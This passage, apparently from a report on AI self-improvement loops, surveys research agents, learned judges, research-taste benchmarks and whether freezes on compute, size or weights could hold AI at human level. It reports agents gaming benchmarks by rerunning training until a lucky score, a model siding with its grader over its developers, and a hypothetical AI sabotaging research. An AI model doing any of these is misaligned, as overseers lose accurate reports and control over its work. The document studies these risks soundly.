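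These results are promising, but they don't show that the judge kept up with the policy. RM-Bench uses a fixed set of answers, while a policy's answers change as it trains. Gupta and Joshi report that one checker's chance of rejecting a wrong answer fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the answers got stronger. The open-ended scores come from language models that may share the judge's preferences. Ten rounds of J-Zero amount to only 150 solver steps, fewer than the policy took to discover some of the biases that Wang and colleagues planted. Step counts are only a rough guide because the runs differ in other ways, but a longer run would be a much harder test.

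A convincing test would grade the judge in every round on the policy's newest answers, using an independent check that neither model trains on. The judge would have to keep approving good answers more often than each common type of bad answer, not just bad answers on average. Any type that passes more often than good answers will spread, as the confident answers did in the example.

Researchers could run this test in mathematics by hiding the answer key from the loop, training the judge along with the model and having it supply every reward, and using the key only to grade the judge. Kenton and colleagues came close in their debate experiments, but they did not train the judge. On open-ended tasks, the check would have to come from experts who don't know which round an answer came from, or from later events, such as whether a forecast came true. Yang and colleagues recommend evaluating the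 policy, its feedback and its tasks separately, because all three can adapt to one another while performance by independent standards stalls or declines.

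## Evidence from open-ended research

Research is hard for humans and models to judge because a project can take months, experts often disagree about the result, and its value may depend on later work. Research also matters more to a self-improving loop than most tasks do, because a model that was good at AI research could improve the loop's training methods and judges.

### Feedback at each step

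A research project has roughly four steps: choosing a question, designing a test, running it, and interpreting the results. Suppose a researcher suspects that chatbots agree with users more readily late in a long conversation. The researcher has to decide whether the question is worth several weeks of work, design conversations that isolate the effect of length, run them on several models, and work out whether any difference is real and important.

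| Step | What feedback exists | How soon | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | colleagues' opinions, then citations and follow-up work | days for opinions, years for the rest | other researchers |
| Designing a test | whether the results settle the question, and at what cost | after the experiment, so minutes to months | the experiment, as a researcher reads it |
| Running it | error messages, logs, sometimes a score | seconds to days | a computer |
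| Judging what it shows | reviews and attempts to repeat the result | weeks to years | reviewers and rival teams |

Running the test is the only step with feedback like that of the loops that work well. When a program crashes, the model gets an error message within seconds and can try again. A verdict on the finished paper comes much later and covers hundreds of decisions, so it gives little indication of which one was wrong.

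Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and observed that systems improve more when the signal used to check their work is stronger. Formal verifiers provide the strongest signal, and a model's opinion of its own work provides the weakest. They treat choosing what to evaluate as a separate bottleneck, since a stronger check on the answer helps little if the question wasn't worth asking.

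### Research tasks with a known answer

PostTrainBench is a research task with a single score. An agent (a language model that works with tools over many steps) gets a fixed time to train a small model, which is then tested on question-answering benchmarks. The best score rose from 9.9% to 23.2% within about six months, according to Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026). Versions trained by the small models' own developers score 51.1%, according to *Trend 6 — RSI for ML research itself*, an online digest of research papers. The digest also reports that the best agent cheated most, with 12 flags for contamination in 84 runs.

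*Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes 50 theoretical physics problems, each of which would take a world expert up to about a day. GPT-6 Astra got 98% of the final answers right, at an average cost of under $3 per problem. The problems were unpublished, so the model could not have memorised the answers. But a physicist had already chosen each question and knew that it had a definite answer, which removes the first step of research and most of the last.

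### Two questions without an answer key

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) included those steps in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent, then asked the papers' authors to review what it wrote. One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional credit for graphics processors, and full web access.

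The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6, but had no complaint about the engineering. The agents reviewed the literature, fixed broken machines and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no help, and their opening hypotheses resembled the authors' own first ideas.

The agents ran into trouble when tests of those hypotheses gave bad results. In the personas project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. In the tabular project, the agent tried six approaches, dropped all of them within 14 hours based on small tests, and spent the remaining days arguing that such a detector was impossible. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called the inference "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

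The agents also had AI reviewers. The system's built-in reviewer never recommended acceptance and raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that the system has a generation-verification gap, meaning it judges papers better than it writes them, which a loop could use for training. They add that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record.

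Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they had their own solutions in mind. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team have publicly doubted that runaway self-improvement is near. A rerun of the tabular project with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reproduced most of the failures, although that agent found better data and used up its budget in just over two days.

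### Ten failures with a score

In another project, agents did much better on research that people had already turned into a measurement. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. Three to five benchmarks measured each behaviour. On each benchmark, a method's result was the share of the possible improvement that it achieved:

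share = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares. A method that achieved 40% on one benchmark and 10% on another would score √(0.4 × 0.1), or 20%. One that achieved 80% and 0% would score zero, so an agent could not score well by improving on only the easiest benchmark.

Five agents, again running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each behaviour in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, got a score and posted the result where the others could build on it. For comparison, 28 safety researchers each spent up to eight hours devising a method for one of seven behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

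The comparison gave the agents an advantage. The researchers submitted one idea without being able to try it, and on three of the seven behaviours no human idea improved the score without harming the model's general abilities. The agents' result was the best of about 150 methods, and picking the highest of many noisy scores inflates it. If all 150 methods were equally good and the noise had a standard deviation of 3 points, the best would look about 8 points better than it was. However, the improvements were not just noise, because the top method also beat the untrained model on a hidden benchmark for all ten behaviours.

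Starting the agents from a researcher's idea gave no better results than letting them choose their own. When scoring is fast and reliable, a good first idea may matter less, because a bad one wastes only half an hour.

Chen and colleagues then had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5's best method raised that version's score on an automated behaviour audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. So a model can help train its successor. But people chose the ten behaviours and the audit, and the work improved the successor's behaviour rather than its research ability. The agents' own weights never changed, so this was amplification without distillation.

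The project also avoided the kind of safety research that worries some critics. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment work is hard to supervise and could produce results that look compelling but contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. Feedback on such work would be wrong as well as slow, and training on that feedback would reward whatever hides the errors.

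### A score that was not enough

In the evidence so far, agents succeed when a task has a score and fail when it doesn't. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an exception. Owen, Bye and their colleagues at Epoch AI asked two models to invent a new method for the training stage after pretraining, and tested it on fixed benchmarks. The goal was to match Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method invented by humans in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper, and each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access.

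GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading, and 15% after adjusting for how much the method slowed training. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models also overstated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until one scored well by chance. Fable 5 described this in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Chen and colleagues found the same practice in their project. They flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating, 26 of them for this reason. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this kind, perhaps partly because their agents had no benchmark number to inflate.

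Lack of computation doesn't easily explain why the Epoch AI agents did worse than the alignment agents. At half an hour each, 150 methods take about 75 hours of processor time, a fortieth of the 3,000 hours each Epoch AI agent had. The difficulty of the target probably matters more. SDPO is a published success, and the comparison leaves out the human projects that tried for something similar and failed. A typical researcher with the same 3,000 hours might not have matched SDPO either.

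Two newer models had apparently been trained on text about SDPO, but this helped less than one might expect. GPT-6 Astra partly rebuilt it and got the best score of any model, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 started to build it and gave up after several bad results. The agent in the tabular project similarly treated a few failed tests as proof that an idea was wrong. An experienced researcher would ask whether the idea or its implementation was at fault, which can't be determined from an error message.

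### Choosing between proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested the first step of research more directly. A language model wrote 135 proposals for AI safety projects, and ten safety researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test has 92 pairs of proposals, and in each pair a researcher was confident that one proposal was clearly better. Other researchers' scores agreed with that choice 77% of the time. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the rest did no better than chance.

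Even 60% may be partly luck, since the best scorer among 19 people choosing by coin toss on 92 pairs would average about 60%. However, Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and it improved by the same amount when it had to rate each proposal separately. Frontier systems such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the models at chance level, so the ability to choose research projects does not seem to come automatically with general capability.

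Baig and colleagues measure agreement with people, since nobody carried out the projects to see which succeeded. Before discussion and filtering, the researchers' preferences matched those of their colleagues only 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. Any training signal of this kind would share this weakness. A commenter on *TASTE* also objected that neither the researchers nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion.

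### Training for research judgement

A loop could get a signal for research judgement from reviewers, from citations or from the results of experiments. Each has a different flaw.

Peer review is noisy. Kirgis and colleagues note that the AI conference NeurIPS has twice had separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have failed a second review. A greater danger than noise, as with learned judges, is that a model learns to write papers that impress reviewers. In the two shadow projects, one outside AI reviewing tool was much more lenient than the others, and both agents gave its praise too much weight.

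Citations take months or years to build up, and fashionable topics attract them as well as good ideas. *TastyBench* asked models to predict which papers would gather citations faster. The models did badly, but *TastyBench* cautions that citation speed may be a flawed measure of research taste. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared models' proposals with what a research community later published. Experts who didn't know the source judged the unmatched AI proposals less feasible, and less likely to succeed, than human papers that the models had failed to anticipate. This is evidence against reading the mismatches as good directions that people had overlooked.

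In *TASTE*, showing models examples of researchers' preferences, a mild form of training, helped GPT-5.6 Sol but not Claude Opus 5. The models' explanations suggest that they often relied on shortcuts, such as noting which techniques a particular researcher liked. Even perfect training on such preferences would require new human data and would only give a model the taste of the people it learned from.

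Of the three signals, only experimental results don't depend on opinion. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, which *Trend 6* summarises, used them in two ways. An evolutionary search, which keeps the ideas that score well and varies them, beat human experts on two tasks in training language models. Reinforcement learning, which changes the weights of the model that proposes the ideas, had the damaging side effect of teaching the model to propose what reliably worked and little else. At the start, 51 of 128 sampled ideas were one of two stock solutions. By the 68th pass through training, 119 of 128 were.

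This is the same narrowing that pass@k tests showed in mathematics, and it does more harm here because a research programme depends on ideas that usually fail. The search kept its gains without changing the model, so it avoided this narrowing but left the model no better at research. Chen and colleagues saw a milder version, in which scores kept rising over a run while the variety of methods declined slightly. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods were versions of one approach.

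An alternative proposal is to train a forecaster to predict whether a method will work before anyone runs it, using the results of past experiments. A good forecaster would let agents save expensive experiments for the most promising ideas, but someone would still need to decide which results are worth having.

### Why the results are weak

There are three plausible explanations for the weak results, and they lead to different expectations.

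If the cause is a missing training signal, models should keep improving at the steps a computer can score but stay poor at the others. The *TASTE* results fit this prediction, since all but one of the models did no better than chance. The Epoch AI experiment fits less well, because the agents had a score to aim at and still failed.

If slow or costly experiments are the cause, success should depend on how many attempts the budget allows. Cost can't explain why two of the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested stopped with most of their money unspent, but realistic experiments are expensive. OpenRSI, a project that builds tests for AI research agents, lists sample tasks that need between 5,815 and 20,864 hours on an H100 processor for each run. Its pretraining task needs 18,432 hours, so a batch of 64 attempts would occupy a thousand processors for seven weeks, while a proof checker can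 grade 64 short proofs almost at once. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI also names compute as a possible constraint on automating its research.

The last possibility is that developers have not yet trained models much on long research projects. Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, point out that models became good at coding after developers put a lot of effort into it, and expect research skills to improve in the same way. In that case, failures such as misjudging time or giving up too early should disappear within a few generations of models, without any new kind of verifier.

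The best evidence for this comes from the second step of research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared how efficiently 20 models and 24 human experts experimented on fixed problems. A model that matches the best expert's score with half as much computation gets a multiplier of 2. For the leading models, this multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and about every 3 months after that, a rate that would increase it sixteenfold in a year. But their final scores doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Models got better at choosing informative experiments much faster than they improved their final results. Because the problems were scored, the result does not show that judgement improves without a score.

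In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models, including the two in the title, completed real tasks from Epoch AI's work to the standard it sets for its employees. If lack of training is the main obstacle, it still limits the newest models.

The explanations may apply to different steps. Choosing a question lacks a good signal, testing a pretraining method is expensive, and managing a six-day budget looks like a skill that models could practise. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluation with newer models and more papers, which could help distinguish the three explanations. If the agents learn to use their time and abandon dead ends, but the authors still find the papers uninteresting, the missing signal is the more likely cause. If the agents succeed on questions that need only small experiments but fail on those that need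 large ones, cost is the more likely cause. If the authors begin to accept the papers with no change in how anyone measures research, the models mainly lacked practice.

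## Could AI be held at human level if such loops work?

A plan to stop at human level needs a rule that inspectors can apply, but a level of ability is hard to define in a rule. By the end of November 2026, AI systems had proved theorems that no person had proved, but nearly all the models tested on *TASTE* chose between research proposals no better than chance. AI had already passed human level if that means matching the best mathematicians, but probably not if it means doing most jobs at least as well as skilled people, which is roughly how Dickens uses it. Hong found that six leading models could not do Epoch AI's own work to the standard it sets for employees. Regulators would probably have to restrict something easier to define, such as network size or training compute, and hope that ability stayed about the same.

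The simplest rule, a ban on larger pretraining runs, would not be enough to hold AI at human level if extra computation finds better answers and training can store them in the same network. Reinforcement learning, training on a model's own output and running thousands of copies could each make AI more capable without a larger pretraining run.

### Three versions of a freeze

| Freeze | Loops it would stop | What could continue |
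|---|---|---|
| Size cap: no network larger than today's | none at first, though each would level off eventually | reinforcement learning, self-play, search, copies |
| Compute cap: a limit on all training compute, including the search for answers to train on | large loops on frontier models | small loops, better algorithms, search and copies after training |
| Weight freeze: no changes to any model's weights | every loop that uses distillation | longer reasoning, repeated attempts, notes, copies |

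A cap on network size would have allowed nearly all the successful loops in games, proof and code. AlphaGo Zero passed the best human players without enlarging its network, and a 7-billion-parameter prover solved more of its target theorems than a far larger model did in a few attempts. Jones's Hex results suggest that a network of fixed size eventually stops improving, but nobody knows at what level a frontier language model would stop. Developers could also get around the cap by combining several networks, as Ataraxos does.

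A compute cap works only if it counts the computation that produces the training data. Otherwise a lab could generate a billion answers, record that computation as ordinary use, and then train on the best ones. Even answers to paying customers can become training data, so the cap would need a rule for which of those answers count.

Better algorithms would also weaken a compute cap over time. Anthropic calls these improvements "compute multipliers" in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes. With a fourfold multiplier, 100 units of compute can train a model that would previously have needed 400. Multipliers stack, so two fourfold multipliers would make a capped compute budget equivalent to one 16 times as large. Anthropic expects Claude to be able to discover some multipliers without help.

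Carlsmith calculates how long a lead in compute would last, using an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a faster estimate, a sixfold improvement each year. The next table applies the same arithmetic to that estimate to show how long a secret project would take to match a leader that had stopped.

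| Secret project's share of the leader's compute | Halving every 8 months | Sixfold improvement each year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27 months | 15 months |
| 1% | 53 months | 31 months |

Progress might slow during a pause because researchers would have less compute for experiments, or it might speed up if AI did more of the research. Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition of countries could prevent dangerous development for at least a few years, especially if it tightened its compute limits as algorithms improved.

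Freezing a model's weights is the only form of limit that would stop distillation altogether. It would still allow amplification, such as the longer searches that let AlphaProof solve more Olympiad problems, but it would prevent the training on problem variants that let AlphaProof solve even more.

A model with frozen weights could also keep notes. *Prosaic Continual Learning* gives the example of a model that can read 1 million tokens at once and needs about 500,000 of them for each task. If every task adds 1,000 tokens of notes and the model does ten tasks a day, the notes fill the remaining space in 50 days. The essay predicts that real gains in intelligence will come only with the next model, which a weight freeze would prohibit.

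The main drawback of a weight freeze is that it would also stop much of the safety research the pause is meant to allow. The agents that reduced deception and sycophancy in small models did so by retraining them in half-hour runs. An exemption for safety research would have to permit the same operations a capability loop uses, so inspectors would have to judge what each training run was for.

### How cheap and how visible is a loop?

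Some published loops are inexpensive to run. Sokota and colleagues trained Ataraxos for under $8,000, using 16 H100 processors for a week. Straka and colleagues used four graphics processors for seven days to train a system that beat the best players of Generals.io. Wilf and colleagues trained a small programming model on eight graphics processors in about a day.

An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second, so 16 of them could perform at most about 10^22 operations in a week. A rule that applied only to training runs above 10^26 operations would not cover a run of that size, which is 10,000 times smaller. University researchers could afford such runs, and an inspector looking for giant data centres would not detect them.

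However, these cheap runs produced game players and small specialised models. Improving a frontier model's ability to do AI research would take much more computing. Ataraxos's budget implies a price of roughly $3 per processor-hour, at which 64 attempts at OpenRSI's pretraining task would cost about $3.5 million. A large company could easily pay that, but the attempts would occupy a thousand processors for about seven weeks, which would be harder to hide than the smaller runs.

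A secret project would not have to pretrain its own model either, because it could start a loop from a model whose weights anyone can download. In an *Interconnects* podcast on 2 December, Lambert (2026) estimated that one such model, Amazon's Ergo, was six months behind the best closed models. A freeze on frontier labs alone would therefore leave many other possible starting points.

Even in a data centre that inspectors already monitor, a loop can look like ordinary use. A network with N parameters needs about 2N operations to generate a token and about 6N to train on one. Suppose a model writes 64 answers of equal length and the lab trains it on the three that are correct. Generating the answers takes 128N operations per token of length, and training takes 18N, so only 12% of the computation is training. The rest resembles answering customers' questions. (GRPO trains on all 64 answers,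 which raises the share to 75%.)

Carlsmith mentions proposals for hardware that would meter how much a model is used and verify what a training run did. Such hardware could help inspectors detect a loop on the chips they monitor. Research on algorithms is much harder to monitor because it needs less conspicuous equipment. Carlsmith warns that enough surveillance to rule out every secret project would be frightening in itself.

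### If the loop masters only mathematics and code

A loop that worked only in fields where answers can be checked exactly could still undermine a freeze at human level. One participant in the discussion under Kidd's post suggested that a system with superhuman skill in mathematics, code and robotics could build more computers and use them to master everything else. A shorter route is AI research, where better code and mathematics could produce methods that get more from the same compute and so improve models in every field.

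According to *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, AI labs are also betting that training on millions of checkable tasks will teach models skills that generalise to open-ended work, so that they can make progress on it for weeks at a time despite errors and ambiguity.

The evidence for both routes is mixed. Yin and colleagues found that training on mathematics improved chat, but much less than training on chat did. When Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method, the models wrote and ran the experiments themselves, but their methods fell far short of a recent one invented by humans. Chess engines are superhuman, but nobody proposes to pause AI because of them. Uneven skill undermines a freeze if it speeds up AI research or is dangerous in itself.

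An AI could be dangerous without being original. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026), Liron argued that a model's weakness at new ideas offers little protection if it can program anything people already know how to build. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agreed that this was a separate danger worth working on, but did not think language models could wipe out humanity and run the world by themselves.

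### Can a language model keep learning?

Byrnes doubts that language models can learn in the open-ended way AlphaZero did, improving for as long as it kept playing. Continual learning is the ability to keep learning from experience, as people do at work. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that many researchers see the lack of continual learning as a major obstacle to general-purpose AI.

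Byrnes explains the problem with a thought experiment in the comments under *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, a March 2026 post. Suppose developers train a language model on text with all linear algebra removed, then give it several textbooks on the subject to read. Byrnes predicts that it could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books. To understand eigenvectors, a reader must first understand matrices and matrix multiplication, and the model has a fixed number of layers to work through those steps before it writes each word. It can write notes, but without changes to its weights, the notes are just more text that it doesn't understand. A human student's brain would change over the weeks she spent reading the books.

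One commenter replied that a model could learn, through reinforcement learning, to write explanations that its own early layers can use. Its stored calculations on those explanations would then work much like new weights. The commenter added that automating AI research might not require much learning this deep, since many easy improvements based on established ideas remain. Another commenter found Byrnes's argument convincing. Byrnes says nobody has run the experiment.

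If Byrnes is right, a weight freeze would be more effective than it looks, because models could not make up for frozen weights by taking notes. But the argument doesn't apply directly to self-play or expert iteration, which change the weights. Byrnes doubts those loops because he believes a closed system of language models cannot come up with useful new concepts and train them into its own weights, but the post does not argue for this separate claim.

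Byrnes also wrote in March that mathematicians had not seen language models invent useful new concepts. Later results weaken this point, especially the 3-SAT algorithm that an internal Claude model found with no human input. But a new algorithm can be made from old concepts, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is so long that it is hard to tell whether it contains new concepts.

Byrnes has partly revised his view. He told Liron that he used to say language models would "plateau" but now thinks that was the wrong word, because a system can keep improving in some ways without ever matching people in others. He also said that, if pressed, he would have guessed that language models would be less capable than they now are. He still expects the main danger to come from a different kind of AI that learns more like the human brain. A freeze designed around today's language models might not cover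 such a system.

### Friction

In his March 2026 essay *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, accepts that AI is improving itself but expects the process to lose efficiency as it grows. He argues that agents are good at improving a single metric, while building a leading model requires balancing many. He also argues that adding more agents brings diminishing returns and that people will still decide who gets billions of dollars' worth of computing.

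Lambert estimates that over 90% of the work in good post-training goes into the last 1–3% of performance. He also recalls that AutoML, an earlier attempt to automate the design of neural networks, caused excitement but never changed his job.

The second point matters for limits on copies. Lambert relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

Here p is the share of the work that can run in parallel and n is the number of workers. If 90% of a research project can run in parallel, 30 agents speed it up 7.7 times, and 10,000 agents speed it up just under ten times. The remaining 10%, such as waiting for a long experiment or a person's decision, limits the speedup. Copies of one model are also likely to have similar ideas. If Lambert is right, a limit on copies would have to be very low to make much difference. However, p could rise if AI took over the decisions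 that people make now.

A reader replied that models will generate better training data for mathematics and code, which will outweigh the growing complexity. Developments since March don't settle the matter. METR calculated that OpenAI's base models have improved much faster, but Lambert had predicted a year or more of rapid progress and denied only that it would keep accelerating. He returned to the subject in the December podcast, which had a segment on the limits of recursive self-improvement.

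Lambert's argument is about the pace of progress, and it offers little reassurance to someone who wants AI to stop at a fixed level. Linear progress would still pass human level, only later, and Lambert says that models might soon be able to replace most remote workers. If he is right about the pace, regulators would have more time to notice that a freeze was failing.

### Would an AI want a better successor?

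The law professor Peter Salib argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that progress might pause at human level because AI systems may not want to build more capable successors. A successor may have different goals and be able to override its maker, which is the same problem people face when they build AI.

Giving the successor the same training objective would not solve this. Suppose a system rewarded for making paper clips came to value bending metal. It trains a successor on the same reward, but the successor discovers that casting clips is faster and comes to value casting. The successor is better by the original reward, but the first system would see it as a rival that wastes metal that could be bent.

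Salib then notes that most people can understand the danger of a misaligned successor, few can improve the best AI, and nobody has solved alignment. If AI gains these abilities in order of difficulty, a system able to improve itself would already know why it shouldn't. It would wait until it had solved alignment, which would give people time to solve the problem first.

This would not stop most of the loops in the evidence so far, because they do not depend on the model's consent. AlphaGo Zero's network had no view about its next version, and the people running the program decided to keep training. Salib also concedes that people could improve AI using narrow systems with no awareness of their own goals. People could also push a model past human level themselves, or run millions of cooperating copies of a human-level one.

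Salib wrote before reasoning models appeared, and later experiments show little of the predicted reluctance. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, and the models in Epoch AI's experiment tried to invent better training methods. These are weak tests because the models were carrying out assigned tasks, Sonnet 5's task was to make the other model behave better, and the models may all lack the lasting goals that Salib's argument assumes.

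A model that did object might sabotage human research by adding bugs or producing misleading results, as Salib suggests AI systems could. That could slow progress, but a model that did this could not be trusted with alignment research.

### Does a loop preserve the model's aims?

The case for pausing at human level assumes that people can use human-level AI to study alignment, so it matters whether a model that is aligned at the start of a loop stays aligned.

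In 2017, Christiano hoped that such a model could keep its aims if it was repeatedly allowed to think for longer and then trained on the results. A commenter quotes him as saying that year that the strategy had a "very good chance, perhaps as high as 50%" of eventually working for state-of-the-art systems of one common type.

The distillation step is the main difficulty. It rewards a new policy for giving the same answers as the slower process, but the policy can give those answers for different reasons. Even a small risk of changing the model's aims adds up over many rounds. If each round had an independent 99% chance of preserving them, the chance of preserving them through 50 rounds would be about 61%.

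The discussion under Christiano's post mentions adversarial training, formal verification and tools for looking inside networks as ways to make distillation safer. Ofer, the commenter who raised the problem, doubted that a system restricted to safe methods could compete. He put the chance that a developer could build an aligned system this way at 30% if it could take up to ten times as long as an unrestricted system, and at 60% if it could take up to 100 times as long. These are one person's guesses from years ago, but they show why careful developers might need a freeze that also applies to their rivals.

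Most current loops are further from Christiano's hope than this suggests, because they don't just let a model think but also reward it for satisfying a verifier or a judge. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested how this affects a model's priorities in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of one reinforcement learning run that had no safety training, and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader.

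The experiment consisted of a single run, and the researchers created the conflict by giving the model artificial beliefs. Safety training might reduce the effect. But the result fits what Kenton and colleagues saw when their model learned to impersonate its judge. In both cases, the model's behaviour changed without the network getting larger.

A safety test from the first day of a freeze would therefore not stay valid if a loop kept running. Carlsmith prefers a system of restraint with new checks at each stage of development, rather than a single pause. With a loop, those checks would have to cover new versions of the same network as well as new networks. They would also have to measure what the model does when it doesn't know what the grader wants, because a model that has learned to agree with its grader could pass a test where the wanted answer is obvious without sharing its developers'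 aims.
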